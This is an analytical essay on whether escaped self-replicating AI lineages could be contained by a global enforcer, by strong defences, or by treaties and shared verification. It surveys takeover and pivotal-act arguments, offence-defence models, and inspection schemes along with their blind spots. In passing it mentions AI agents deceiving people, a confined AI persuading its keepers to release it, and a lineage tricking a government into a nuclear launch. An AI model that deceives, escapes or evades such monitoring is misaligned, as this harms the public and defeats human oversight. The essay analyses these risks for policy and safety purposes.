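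Another critique, *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that continued technological development isn't guaranteed. Both objections are weaker for AI replicators, because an agent can start copying itself without anyone wanting a catastrophe, and stopping development wouldn't remove weights that people have already downloaded.

Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that people can identify the catastrophic ones and avoid developing them. This comes late for AI replicators, since the models and methods are already available. He also argues that totalitarian rule drives people into the apocalyptic residual. If he is right, oppressive surveillance could increase the number of people it is meant to catch.

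### Good AIs against bad ones

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the obvious alternative, letting trustworthy AIs hunt down dangerous ones, would work. He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. According to a machine-written abstract, which is a weak source, his *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) gives four reasons why powerful good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, the defenders may lack resources, and some bad AGIs may have to be prevented from coming into existence at all. He thinks that better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society are unlikely to solve these problems.

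*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) describes another obstacle, the law. A defensive AI that obeys its owners would have to stay within the law, because the owners are liable for what it does. It could not, for example, break into a stranger's computer to delete a replicator, but the replicator would not be restrained in this way. If the AI broke the law anyway, the public backlash might be so strong that it would have to take over the world to keep defending it. A legislature could avoid this by authorising such break-ins, but only within its own borders.

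Byrnes is left with three drastic options. Somebody could forcibly prevent anyone from creating AGI. Friendly but non-corrigible AGIs, which would not let people correct them or switch them off, could defend the world. Or people could build a massive defence system against all AGIs after one had caused a catastrophe.

These three options point towards a single enforcer to different degrees. Forcible prevention needs the power to act inside every country, including those that object. AGIs that nobody can switch off would themselves be enforcers, though there could be several. Many countries could in principle build the defence system together. Byrnes thinks all three are unlikely, because safe and sufficiently powerful AGIs are hard to build, responsible people would hesitate to use them aggressively, and imperfect execution could be disastrous. Even if he is right that ordinary defences would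 fail, he gives little reason to expect the drastic ones to succeed.

### More and more players

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd (2024) argues that disaster could happen even if no AI ever goes rogue. He assumes that the first AGIs will follow their owners' orders, because the people in charge will want that and because it is easier than giving an AI good values of its own. The owners could then attempt a "pivotal act", a step that stops anyone else from developing AGI. If AI improves fairly slowly, they would do this by hacking rival projects and then monitoring the world to prevent new ones. The attempt might fail or start a nuclear war, and the owners might not dare to try.

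Without a pivotal act, AGIs that can improve themselves spread to more and more owners. Herd expects that someone will eventually order one to hide, build up its intelligence and its factories, and take over. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others whatever they do, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if all betray. The game is played only once, because nobody can punish a successful takeover in a later round.

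The comparison fits an owner who wants to rule the world. An owner who would be content with peace, and would attack only out of fear that someone else will attack first, is in a different game, where reliable reassurance could be enough to keep the peace. Herd worries that a growing group of owners will include both kinds, and that the more selfish ones will move first.

The risk of an attack depends heavily on the number of owners. If each has a 0.1% chance per year of ordering an attack, then with nine owners, as many as there are states with nuclear weapons, the chance of an attack is 0.9% a year, or about 59% over a century. With 1,000 owners it is 63% in a single year. One commenter on Herd's post replies that more players also mean more deterrence, because an aggressor faces an alliance of everyone else. For this to lower the total risk, each owner's chance of attacking would have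 to fall faster than the number of owners grows. Deterrence also works only if the others can identify and reach the attacker, but Herd's attacker hides, underground or far from Earth if necessary.

Herd thinks that a handful of superintelligent AIs under a few governments could coexist for a time but "not indefinitely", unless the AIs invent ways of coordinating that nobody has yet proposed. He hopes that the first group to control an AGI will declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits broadly, and enforce the ban with as little force as possible. But he also considers several owners with similar values performing the pivotal act together, and a coalition of loosely cooperating AGIs monitoring everybody, perhaps with encryption to protect privacy. He rejects lasting coexistence mostly because he has found no workable scheme for it, and he says the subject isn't really his area.

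### Tyre's conditions

Tyre, in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, whom Herd quotes, works out when a pivotal act would be needed. It depends on which weapon or method of attack decides a conflict between powerful AIs. Two things must be true of it:

- Either attackers have the advantage over defenders, or the more intelligent side has the advantage over the side with more resources.
- Someone can develop and use it cheaply or quietly.

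Tyre illustrates how intelligence trades off against resources with two AIs that command fleets of drones, one 50% smarter than the other. If the less intelligent AI needs only a few extra drones to compensate, resources decide the battle. If it needs vastly more, intelligence decides it, and even a slightly smarter opponent is very dangerous.

Nuclear weapons show why cost and secrecy matter. There is not much defence against a nuclear launch except the threat of retaliation. But the weapons need scarce uranium and complicated industry, so the international community has kept them to about nine states. Tyre thinks the world would have very little hope of preventing the spread or use of nuclear weapons if anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by running a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

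If either condition failed, a large number of reasonably trustworthy AIs could defend the world even against the most powerful system, provided that it wasn't far ahead of the next best and that the AIs didn't collude. Tyre expects both conditions to hold, because the attacker chooses how to attack. If there were 20 possible methods, each with an independent 5% chance of favouring the attacker, the chance that at least one did would be 64%. New technology keeps adding methods, as when mounted knights displaced the phalanx and firearms displaced the knights, and AI scientists might add more every few months.

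A reader gave Tyre two counterexamples. Russia had many ways to attack Ukraine and still could not conquer it. German submarines had a stranglehold on Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany lost. Tyre is unsure how to interpret these cases, and suggests that wars of annihilation have been rare and that lopsided conflicts leave few examples because they end quickly or never start.

The examples do weaken the inference. The 64% calculated above is the chance that the attacker has an advantage somewhere, and an advantage somewhere may not be enough to win. A replicator that outwits every defender on cheap television boxes might survive there for decades without being able to do irreparable damage. The next section covers how often attack beats defence in practice.

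### The combined argument

Put together, the case for a single enforcer has five premises.

1. One missed lineage can be enough to cause an irrecoverable catastrophe. Tyre supplies the reason, since an attacker needs only one method that works, and Herd adds that the first to strike probably wins.
2. Attempts never stop. Bostrom's apocalyptic residual and Herd's growing number of owners both support this.
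3. A lineage, or the people building one, can hide wherever nobody is looking. Herd describes the hiding places, and Tyre the weapons that someone could develop quietly.
4. Only detection that covers the whole world can close the gap. This is the purpose of Bostrom's panopticon, and his evolutionary argument also shows the cost of leaving out a region.
5. Detection is useless unless somebody can act on it against any resistance. Bostrom's call for global governance and Byrnes's forcible prevention both address this.

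The conclusion is that only a body that can find AI replicators everywhere, and that no one can resist, could keep them suppressed indefinitely.

The first two premises make an eventual catastrophe likely only if the yearly risk doesn't fall fast enough.

One of Herd's commenters objects to the fourth premise by proposing that a treaty body monitor only the factories that make advanced chips, and that every new AI chip stop working without a regular supply of certificates from that body. Herd replies that governments would sign and then cheat, that skilled states could defeat the locks on chips in their possession, and that existing chips will probably be enough once algorithms improve. Zhou and Freeman's experiments on cheap devices strengthen his last point for small replicators. But replicators confined to such devices may be less dangerous, so controlling the best chips could still reduce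 the chance that a missed lineage becomes catastrophic.

The largest gap in the argument is between the fifth premise and the conclusion. If a government refuses to let anyone remove a lineage from computers on its territory, the enforcers must be stronger than that government and its allies. They don't have to be stronger than all other governments combined, as a single enforcer would be. A coalition of most major states could be strong enough even if no member could overrule the rest.

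The argument rules out the coalition only if we also assume that independent enforcers cannot stay willing and united forever. Herd comes closest to asserting this, but as a judgement he would like others to prove wrong.

### If striking first wins, is prevention easy?

A commenter on Herd's post noticed an apparent contradiction. Herd claims that a pivotal act would be difficult, but also that the first to attack would probably win, and a winning attack would itself be a pivotal act. If the attacker can stop everyone else from building a rival AI, then a well-meaning group with the same abilities could have done so earlier, and preventing rivals wasn't so hard. Otherwise, a new AI may displace the winner.

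Herd accepts that the same capabilities serve both purposes, but he answers that a successful act can still be difficult because it may be bloody and dangerous. Decent people will therefore hesitate longer than ruthless ones, perhaps until the only remaining options are even bloodier, such as nuclear war. He worries that the worst actor will be the one who uses the capability.

This reply removes the contradiction but changes the claim. The obstacle to prevention is now mainly moral reluctance or a lack of nerve, and the question becomes who will be the enforcer. The objection also still applies to a well-meaning enforcer. If no one can stop new AIs from appearing after a first strike, a well-meaning group can't either, so a single enforcer would not suffice.

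The commenter assumes that an attacker wants to keep what it wins. An attacker that only wants to destroy, or doesn't care what it destroys, has an easier task because it doesn't have to prevent anything afterwards. Herd similarly remarks that explosions are harder to stop than to set off by surprise. So a catastrophic first strike could be easy even if lasting prevention is hard, which would be the worst combination for a defender.

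Another commenter on Herd's post notes that people use "pivotal act" to mean either gaining permanent control of the world or preventing any other AGI from gaining such control for the foreseeable future. Prevention might be much easier. However, it would have to be renewed as technology changed, so it would gain time but would not by itself make the policing reliable indefinitely.

### Assadi's three conditions

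Byrnes, Herd and Tyre mostly ask what would happen if there were no enforcer. Assadi asks what could take its place. His subject is what he calls an evolutionary future, one in which competition leads the world somewhere that almost nobody would have chosen. He identifies three conditions, any one of which could in principle prevent it:

- A world government could ban practices that give an advantage in competition but that people don't want.
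- Strong multilateral coordination could let a group of states or other actors prevent such practices together.
- A strong defensive advantage could let each community ignore its competitors and live as it chose.

He gives small historical examples of the two alternatives to government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved along one spot each day. They monitored and enforced this themselves. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans had something like a strong defensive advantage before ships could reach them, since no farming society could compete for their land. These examples show that the conditions can exist, but neither involved an opponent that could hide or copy itself, so we can't infer from them whether either condition would hold against AI replicators.

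Assadi thinks it difficult to see how an evolutionary future could be avoided if all three conditions were absent. Anyone who agrees can calculate a minimum probability for it:

*P*(evolutionary future) ≥ *P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination, given no world government) × *P*(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

With illustrative values of 80%, 70% and 70%, the result is at least 39%. It is a minimum because a world government, for example, could restrain competition, but its rulers might not do so, and it might not last. Assadi points out that even a government that lasted a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time left before the Earth ceases to support life.

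The same three conditions apply to AI replicators. With a strong defensive advantage, each country could keep lineages off its own computers and withstand attacks from elsewhere, whatever other countries tolerated. With strong coordination, states would jointly remove lineages wherever they appeared. A world government with irresistible force would remove them itself. Moderately good defences combined with a moderately good treaty might also be enough.

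The claim that only a single enforcer would suffice implies that defence, coordination and every mixture of the two will fail. Someone who expects defences to fail but treaties to hold could accept the weaker claim that the world needs a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, and still deny that it needs a single enforcer.

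## Could strong defences make a global enforcer unnecessary?

The case for a single enforcer depends on one escaped lineage being able to do irreparable harm. If it can't, nobody has to find every copy. Criminals have spread malware over the internet for decades and no authority has eradicated it, but most people can live with it because it rarely does lasting damage. The strong defensive advantage Assadi describes would make AI replicators a similar nuisance. It would mainly reduce one of the four factors in the hazard, the chance that a missed lineage becomes catastrophic.

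### What the offence-defence balance measures

The offence-defence balance compares the cost of a successful attack with the cost of preventing one. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is 3:1 in the defender's favour. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this ratio applies only to a particular kind of attack between particular opponents, so AI could favour defence on office computers and attack in biology. They also show that the ratio can change as both sides spend more.

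A function *F*(*A*, *D*) gives the success an attacker can expect after investing *A* against a defender who has invested *D*. The ease of attack is *D* divided by the smallest *A* that achieves a chosen degree of success. If both sides double their investment, this ratio can rise or fall even without new weapons. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because an army can go around it, so completing the wall much more than doubles its value. In 1940, Germany went around the Maginot Line, France's border fortifications, by invading through Belgium.

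For software, Garfinkel and Dafoe model a race to find zero days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders don't. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, each unit of effort finds one, and chance decides which. As long as neither side's effort exceeds *N*, the attacker can expect

zero days = *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

When an attacker and a defender search equally hard for the same ten flaws, the attacker ends up with an average of 0.9 zero days if each side finds one flaw, 2.5 if each finds five, 0.9 if each finds nine, and none if each finds all ten. More effort on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

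The same pattern appears in their model of an army trying to break through a defended front. They expect it wherever four conditions hold:

- A fully guarded point withstands attack.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully guard every point.
- With less investment, the defender leaves gaps.
- The attack fails if it fails at every point, and does damage if it succeeds at any.

Missiles fired at a warship are probably an exception, because if the ship launched enough interceptors to cover every path, they would get in one another's way. If the ship fires two interceptors at each missile and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, 4% of the missiles get through. That is four out of 100 and 40 out of 1,000, so the attacker gains whenever both sides add missiles.

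AI tools that find software flaws let both attackers and defenders search more thoroughly. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this could help either side in the short run. More searching may help attackers at first, but if both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders. In the long run, the tools would favour defence if defenders could use them to find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

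Their model assumes that no new flaws appear, but they are easy to add. Suppose programmers introduce 100 flaws a year, each side takes a year on average to find any given flaw, and defenders fix what they find at once. Attackers find 50 flaws a year first, and each stays usable for another year on average, so about 50 are usable at any time. If AI makes both sides ten times faster, attackers still find 50 a year first, but each lasts only about five weeks. About five are then usable at any time, so a lineage has a tenth as many ways into other machines.

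This benefit depends on fixes reaching the machines. If owners take a year to install each fix, at least 100 flaws are open at any time, no matter how quickly anyone finds them. Attackers can also learn about a flaw by studying the fix. Cheap television boxes that nobody updates would stay vulnerable even if defenders had excellent tools.

Palisade's replication experiments provide little evidence about the balance between attack and defence, because nobody was defending the servers. The July attack on Hugging Face is slightly more informative, because the target was a working company, which detected the attack within days.

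### Proposals for a world that is hard to attack

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave the defensive strategy its best-known name, d/acc. According to Fortune (2023), his essay *My techno-optimism* was a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shared Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology, but he wanted people to develop protective technologies, such as vaccines and secure software, ahead of those that help attackers. Haig's *Vitalik publishes one-year retrospective on d/acc manifesto* reports that the name stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". The strategy would mainly reduce the chance that a replicator lineage that enforcers miss becomes catastrophic.

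Buterin's follow-up essay of January 2025, as summarised by Coinlive, added two measures. The first would make users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm, which would give companies a reason to prevent escapes and so reduce the number from each source. The second is a worldwide "soft pause" on industrial AI hardware, which Buterin suggested could cut available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI machines would run only while several international bodies kept signing authorisations for them.

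The pause resembles the certificate scheme that one of Herd's commenters proposed, and it would not affect copies already running on smart ovens. With this pause, the best-known advocate of defence is also asking for a global emergency brake.

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann focus on secure software and argue that engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s. Their best example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers proved mathematically that it is secure, and it withstood a simulated attack by professional hackers that no other software had withstood. According to *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, each component of seL4 can use only the parts of the system it has explicit permission to use, so an intruder who takes over one component gains very little.

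A correct mathematical proof that software is secure holds however intelligent the attacker is, so a system that people secure this way today could remain secure against an ASI. An agent running inside such a system could not hack its way out, which would reduce the number of escapes. If the rest of the world's computers were equally secure, an agent that did get out could break into few of them.

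However, seL4's proof assumes that the hardware behaves as modelled, so a secret trap door in a chip could defeat it. People can also be tricked. Bostrom warned that a confined AI might persuade its keepers to release it, which Peterson and colleagues find implausible. But agents have already tried to deceive people, as in the Epoch AI incident.

Peterson and colleagues also want many AIs to serve different people, with none able to dominate. In their view, corporations and states are already superintelligences of a kind, and institutions such as the US constitution have kept them in check reasonably well. They argue that if designers can give the first powerful AI good goals, they should be able to prevent it from seizing power. This may be true of careful designers, but a lineage of replicators can start from an AI whose owner was careless.

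In 2025, the Foresight Institute's *Tech Tree for Secure Multipolar AI* turned similar ideas into a research map. The institute is a non-profit that promotes advanced technology, and Peterson and Duettmann worked there. The map breaks each of its five goals down into the technical capabilities it needs, the problems holding them up, and possible solutions. Aligned agents and secure AI would reduce escapes, and transparent AI would help monitors miss fewer of them. Cooperation among AIs and ways for them to work together on private data might make a missed lineage less dangerous by helping its opponents coordinate better.

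Herd asked what would stop an AGI from working outside this system. He thinks the system holds only if no private group can get enough GPUs to develop its AGI into an ASI. The five goals describe only how well-behaved AIs could cooperate, so stopping the others still requires good defences or enforcement.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against trying to keep powerful AI in few hands. They say such non-proliferation is hard to enforce because knowledge spreads and costs fall, and that it concentrates AI in a few organisations whose failure would affect everyone. They prefer resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, email filters can protect people from fraudulent messages whichever AI wrote them. Resilience reduces the chance of catastrophe without reducing the number of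 possible sources of catastrophe, which may well grow. However, it depends on defenders adapting as fast as AI improves.

### Is one gap enough?

Tyre argues that an attacker needs only one method that works. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* makes a similar argument, which it calls the "single domain theorem". If attackers can win in one domain, and winning there is enough to take over the world, success in every other domain doesn't help the defenders.

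The theorem is true almost by definition. The important question is whether dominating any single domain is sufficient for taking over the world. Buterin has said that offence dominating in one domain is not by itself a failure condition, which is compatible with the theorem. For example, a lineage that could break into any television box would dominate that domain but still be far from taking over the world.

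Whether a lineage can succeed by getting past one barrier depends on how many others remain. If it faced five independent barriers that each stop 90% of attempts, its chance of success would be one in 100,000, compared with one in ten for a single barrier. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this the Swiss cheese model, because each slice covers the holes in the one before. It warns that a short route can defeat such layered defences, for example if an AI escapes during training and persuades someone to connect it to a weapon of mass destruction. Flaws that the barriers share would also defeat them.

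### Biology and nuclear weapons

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* rates cyberspace as "moderately offense dominant" and biology as "strongly offense dominant". The authors call these ratings speculative and wrote the post partly with AI, so the ratings deserve little weight by themselves. But there is a plausible reason for the difference: an AI might design a new pathogen faster than people could detect it and distribute a vaccine. Software companies can update a billion computers in a day, but nobody can vaccinate a billion people that quickly. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, so it is unclear whether their four conditions hold in biology.

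Monitoring to prevent such attacks would also be extremely intrusive. Peterson and colleagues estimate that it would have to roughly match that of a pervasive surveillance state, because a few people in a small laboratory can prepare an attack. They cite the illegal drug trade as evidence that large criminal networks can survive decades of policing. They would prefer automated monitors that reveal nothing to people unless a clear, previously agreed criterion is met.

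For future weapons that assemble matter atom by atom, they propose an "active shield", a network of machines that detect attacks, resist them and watch one another. The network would "create and maintain an effective monopoly of force". Their decentralised approach would therefore produce something close to a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, since nobody could resist the network even though nobody would rule it. They recommend that all parties deploy the shield at the same time, because whoever could deploy one first might attack the others. They see no simple way to remove this temptation.

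Unlike human terrorists, an AI lineage runs on computers, so it has to get a person or a machine to make the pathogen for it. Companies that synthesise DNA could screen every order, and there are far fewer of them to guard than the eight billion people a pathogen could infect. One careless supplier would leave a gap, so screening would have to cover every country with such companies.

Nuclear weapons raise a similar problem. In a comment on *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, Herd calls them "the gun humanity has pointed at its own head". A lineage would not need to build any, because it could deceive a government into launching its own. Once missiles are in the air, adding more on both sides favours the attacker, as it does with the warship. Defenders therefore have to prevent the launch, and only about nine states have nuclear weapons to protect. Those states can isolate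 their command systems from other networks and require several people to confirm an order. But secure software can't stop false information from misleading the people who give the orders.

Herd thinks these kinds of defences would work against AGI but not against an ASI that can invent and plan at a superhuman level. He expects them to add only months to years of safety. Proven software is immune to clever attackers, which partly answers Herd, but the proof covers only the software. An ASI could look for a way around it, such as a new weapon.

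Even if better defences made it harder for lineages to spread, they could leave states worse off by reducing a strong offensive advantage to an intermediate one. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states choosing how heavily to arm and whether to attack. A strong defensive advantage is best for both, because attack is difficult and keeping the peace takes little military spending. An intermediate offensive advantage is worst, because deterrence requires heavy spending and wars are large when they happen. A strong offensive advantage is less bad because wars, although likely, tend to be shorter and cheaper.

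### Does everyone have to adopt the defences?

According to Peterson and colleagues, a security mechanism that costs even 3% more than the insecure alternative is unlikely to be widely adopted. Their design for a trustworthy processor would cost at least ten times as much in performance. Companies also have little reason to invest early, because small projects rarely attract attackers, and large ones have enough money to manage their weaknesses without fixing them. Peterson and colleagues expect that even after a major breach, people would just spend more on familiar methods that don't work.

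Peterson and colleagues see more hope in replacing insecure systems gradually. Building codes let owners keep unsafe houses but require them to add earthquake reinforcement when they renovate. Blockchains are another example, because attackers can immediately steal money from insecure programs, so those programs don't last long. In 2016, hackers took $60 million in cryptocurrency from The DAO, an investment program running on Ethereum. Ethereum itself was not at fault, but its community changed the system to undo the theft, a change that Peterson and colleagues consider a terrible precedent.

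Defences can stop a lineage from growing without protecting every machine, just as vaccination can stop an epidemic without reaching everybody. Under the favourable assumptions used earlier, Palisade's figures implied that each copy would make 14 to 29 others. If a fraction *c* of the targets became immune and copies attacked at random, that number, *R*, would fall to *R* × (1 − *c*). To push it below one, defenders would have to protect about 93% of targets if *R* is 14, and 97% if it is 29.

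Replicators may not attack at random, however. If a copy can easily search for unprotected machines, it won't waste attempts on protected ones. At the 6% success rate in Palisade's chain tests, it would have to find an average of just under 17 unprotected machines for each new copy it made, however many protected ones there were. Protecting 97% of a billion devices would still leave 30 million open. A lineage that searched this way could keep growing until it had taken most of those, so defence limits how large a lineage can become even when it can't stop its growth.

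Defence also works better than policing when some countries don't take part. Bostrom's tax on pure competitors fails if one region refuses it, but a country that secures its own computers, laboratories and weapons benefits even if its neighbours do nothing. It will face attacks from machines abroad, but it could require that devices sold on its territory be secure, and manufacturers might then sell the same devices elsewhere. An international agreement would still help.

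### Could a lineage win by growing faster?

A lineage that can't destroy civilisation might still gradually take over its resources. In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano examined what he called the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that well-meaning people with trustworthy AIs can copy any strategy a hostile AI uses to gain influence, then use the gains for their own purposes. If the assumption holds, rogue AIs that start with 1% of the world's resources should stay at about 1%. Christiano didn't claim that the assumption was simply true, and discussed several ways it could fail.

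In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised the important problem of competing with an agent that has "locust-like" values and wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn up an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. All sides in an ordinary arms race would prefer to avoid it, so an agreement could help them all. Even an AI that only wanted to make paperclips would have a reason to agree to slower expansion, because it needs the material for paperclips. A locust-like agent would have no reason to agree, and others can't copy its strategy without destroying what they hoped to gain.

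AI replicators resemble locusts more closely than most hypothetical AIs do, because natural selection could make a lineage behave like locusts whatever goals its maker gave it. Like Bostrom's pure competitors, such a lineage would need to grow only slightly faster than its rivals to dominate eventually.

Carlsmith lists other disadvantages that don't depend on locusts. Well-meaning people refuse to use some effective methods, such as lying and stealing, and they have to protect fragile human bodies. The law also limits how far an owner's AI can compete for money. According to *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, law-abiding AIs could take most of the paid work and leave replicators little to live on, but they wouldn't compete with them in theft or on the dark web. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of constraint on competition, at least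 from locust-like agents, though he also finds the necessary control frightening.

He also concedes that he chose the opponent to suit his argument, since nobody has to create locust-like agents. Their advantage also depends on how easily they can take resources from others. One reader of his argument estimated about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space, since whoever reaches resources first could protect them easily. On that estimate, leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value. On Earth, nearly all computers already have owners. If those owners can protect them easily, fast growth only lets a lineage take over the remaining undefended computers sooner.

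### How many escapes could defence tolerate?

The number of escapes matters less if each one is less dangerous. The table shows how low the chance of catastrophe per missed lineage must be to meet two of the targets discussed earlier, a yearly hazard of 0.01% and the natural level of about 1 in 870,000.

| Lineages that defenders miss | Highest tolerable chance of catastrophe for each, at a 0.01% yearly hazard | The same, at the level of natural dangers |
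|---|---|---|
| 1 every ten years | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| 10 a year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 8.7 million |
| 1,000 a year | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 870 million |

If ten lineages escaped every year and nobody hunted any of them, five independent barriers that each stopped 90% of attempts would just meet the first target. Moderately good policing would reduce the number of barriers needed. If defenders caught 99% of the escapes, three would be enough, even if the other 1% were never caught.

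However, the table treats each lineage's attempt as independent. If one lineage finds a route past all the barriers and others learn it, their chance of getting through rises from almost zero to almost certain. Defenders would then have to notice the discovery and close the route before a second lineage used it.

For policing to be indefinitely reliable, the danger also has to keep falling. Software defences could achieve this if finding and installing fixes kept getting faster. In the example with 100 new flaws a year, doubling the speed of both sides halves the number of flaws that attackers can use at any time. Suppose both speeds doubled every ten years, owners kept pace in installing fixes, and the hazard were proportional to the number of usable flaws. A hazard that started at 0.1% a year would then add up to about 1.4% over all time.

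We have no comparable reason to expect the danger from pathogens or nuclear weapons to halve on schedule, so the tolerance for escapes applies mostly to what lineages can do on computers. A world with secure computers could tolerate many escaped lineages running on neglected devices if almost none could obtain a pathogen or cause a nuclear launch. It would then have to protect DNA suppliers, laboratories and nuclear command systems, which are far fewer than the world's computers. But these are spread across many countries, and each government can secure only the ones in its own country.

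## Could treaties or a network of enforcers do the job?

Protecting sites in many countries requires governments to cooperate. Under shared enforcement, several independent bodies watch for forbidden AI and act against it, and none can overrule all the others. Researchers have worked out the details mainly for the related problem of stopping anyone from building an ASI, so their designs only partly fit AI replicators.

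### What a treaty would require

Draft treaties have existed since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* adapted principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building ASI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards ASI until people know how to build it safely.

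Within 120 days, each member country would find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would make sure these clusters were in declared facilities and register them with the coalition's technical body. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

The coalition would then monitor how people use the chips. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations by a chip), which is slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 needed, and require approval for runs above 10²². Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Monitoring could include on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and meters for power, heat and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun some of the work to check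 that the owner had declared it truthfully. If they could not tell what a chip was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes AI cheaper to train. To enforce this, members would interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

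The United States and China would each run their own verification, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. If a member suspected a hidden site elsewhere, it could ask for a "challenge inspection". The coalition's Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would have to approve it unanimously. The host country would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime.

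If a country broke the rules, the others would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could go on to disrupt its AI projects. Chips kept in known places would be easier to disable. Countries that refused to join the treaty could not buy AI chips or the machines for making them. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, also suggest that an international body certify countries, rather than companies, as meeting agreed standards. Members would refuse imports whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. A country that harboured dangerous AI would then lose much of its trade.

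However, the MIRI draft would miss most AI replicators. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. In Palisade's experiments, a small model copied itself to machines with a single GPU, so 1,000 copies on separate machines might not include one cluster big enough to declare. Scher and colleagues also accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public.

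The treaty would still reduce the danger by preventing people from training more capable models. Replicators that escaped would be weaker, and any lineage that went undetected would be less likely to cause a catastrophe. But if an existing model could already cause one, members would have to control what people run as well as what they train. Scher and colleagues expect this to require more invasive measures. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think such monitoring would be morally undesirable even if it were possible.

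They don't claim their treaty would last indefinitely either. They want it to continue until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades, and concede that it might fail earlier because of a country outside it or a secret project in a member country.

### Six ways to check

A treaty works only as well as its members can detect cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, divides this task into checking that declared computing is what its owner says it is and checking that there is no undeclared computing. It describes six largely independent "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle do both.

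| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | The chip records what it does for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and the supplier may be untrustworthy |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared use | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters estimate total computing from power use, for example, and compare it with the declared total | Needs separate, trusted computers for the analysis |
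| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications reveal violations | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The layers that rely on people are available almost immediately. According to Baker and colleagues, cheaters could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The six layers apply only to large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months.

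A lineage running on other people's devices would escape nearly all of these layers. It has no staff to interview and no employees who might report it, and hijacked devices such as television boxes have no network taps. Intelligence agencies could still look for it, as could internet providers and security companies, which Baker and colleagues had no reason to include. The layers are more useful for monitoring the sources of replicators, because they could reveal a laboratory whose models were escaping or a state preparing to release a replicator.

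### Can five inspectors replace one?

Suppose a country hides a forbidden data centre, and each inspecting body has an independent 60% chance per year of finding it. The chance that at least one of *n* bodies finds it within a year is 1 − 0.4ⁿ, or 60% with one body, 84% with two, 94% with three and 99% with five. Five such bodies are therefore as effective as a single one with a 99% chance, so worldwide detection doesn't require a single enforcer.

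But a year is a long time for a replicator. If the chance of discovery is the same every day, five inspectors have only a 32% chance of finding the target in the first month, and take 55 days to reach an even chance. A country whose training run takes a year can't do much with a hidden data centre in 55 days, but a lineage that doubled every three days could grow more than 260,000-fold if it found enough machines. It would probably become conspicuous long before that, so its actual growth would be smaller. Still, finding 99% of lineages within three days would take about 600 such inspectors, or five that each worked 120 times as fast.

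### Where sharing may break down

The calculation assumes that the inspectors' mistakes are independent. If none of them can recognise 5% of hidden sites, adding inspectors cannot raise the detection rate above 95%. Sharing information helps inspectors find more sites, but it can also cause them to miss the same ones. If the American and Chinese verifiers both rely on the technical body's register of chips, one forged entry could mislead them both. The best protection is to use methods that fail for different reasons, as Baker and colleagues recommend, because someone who can fool a power meter may be unable to silence a whistleblower.

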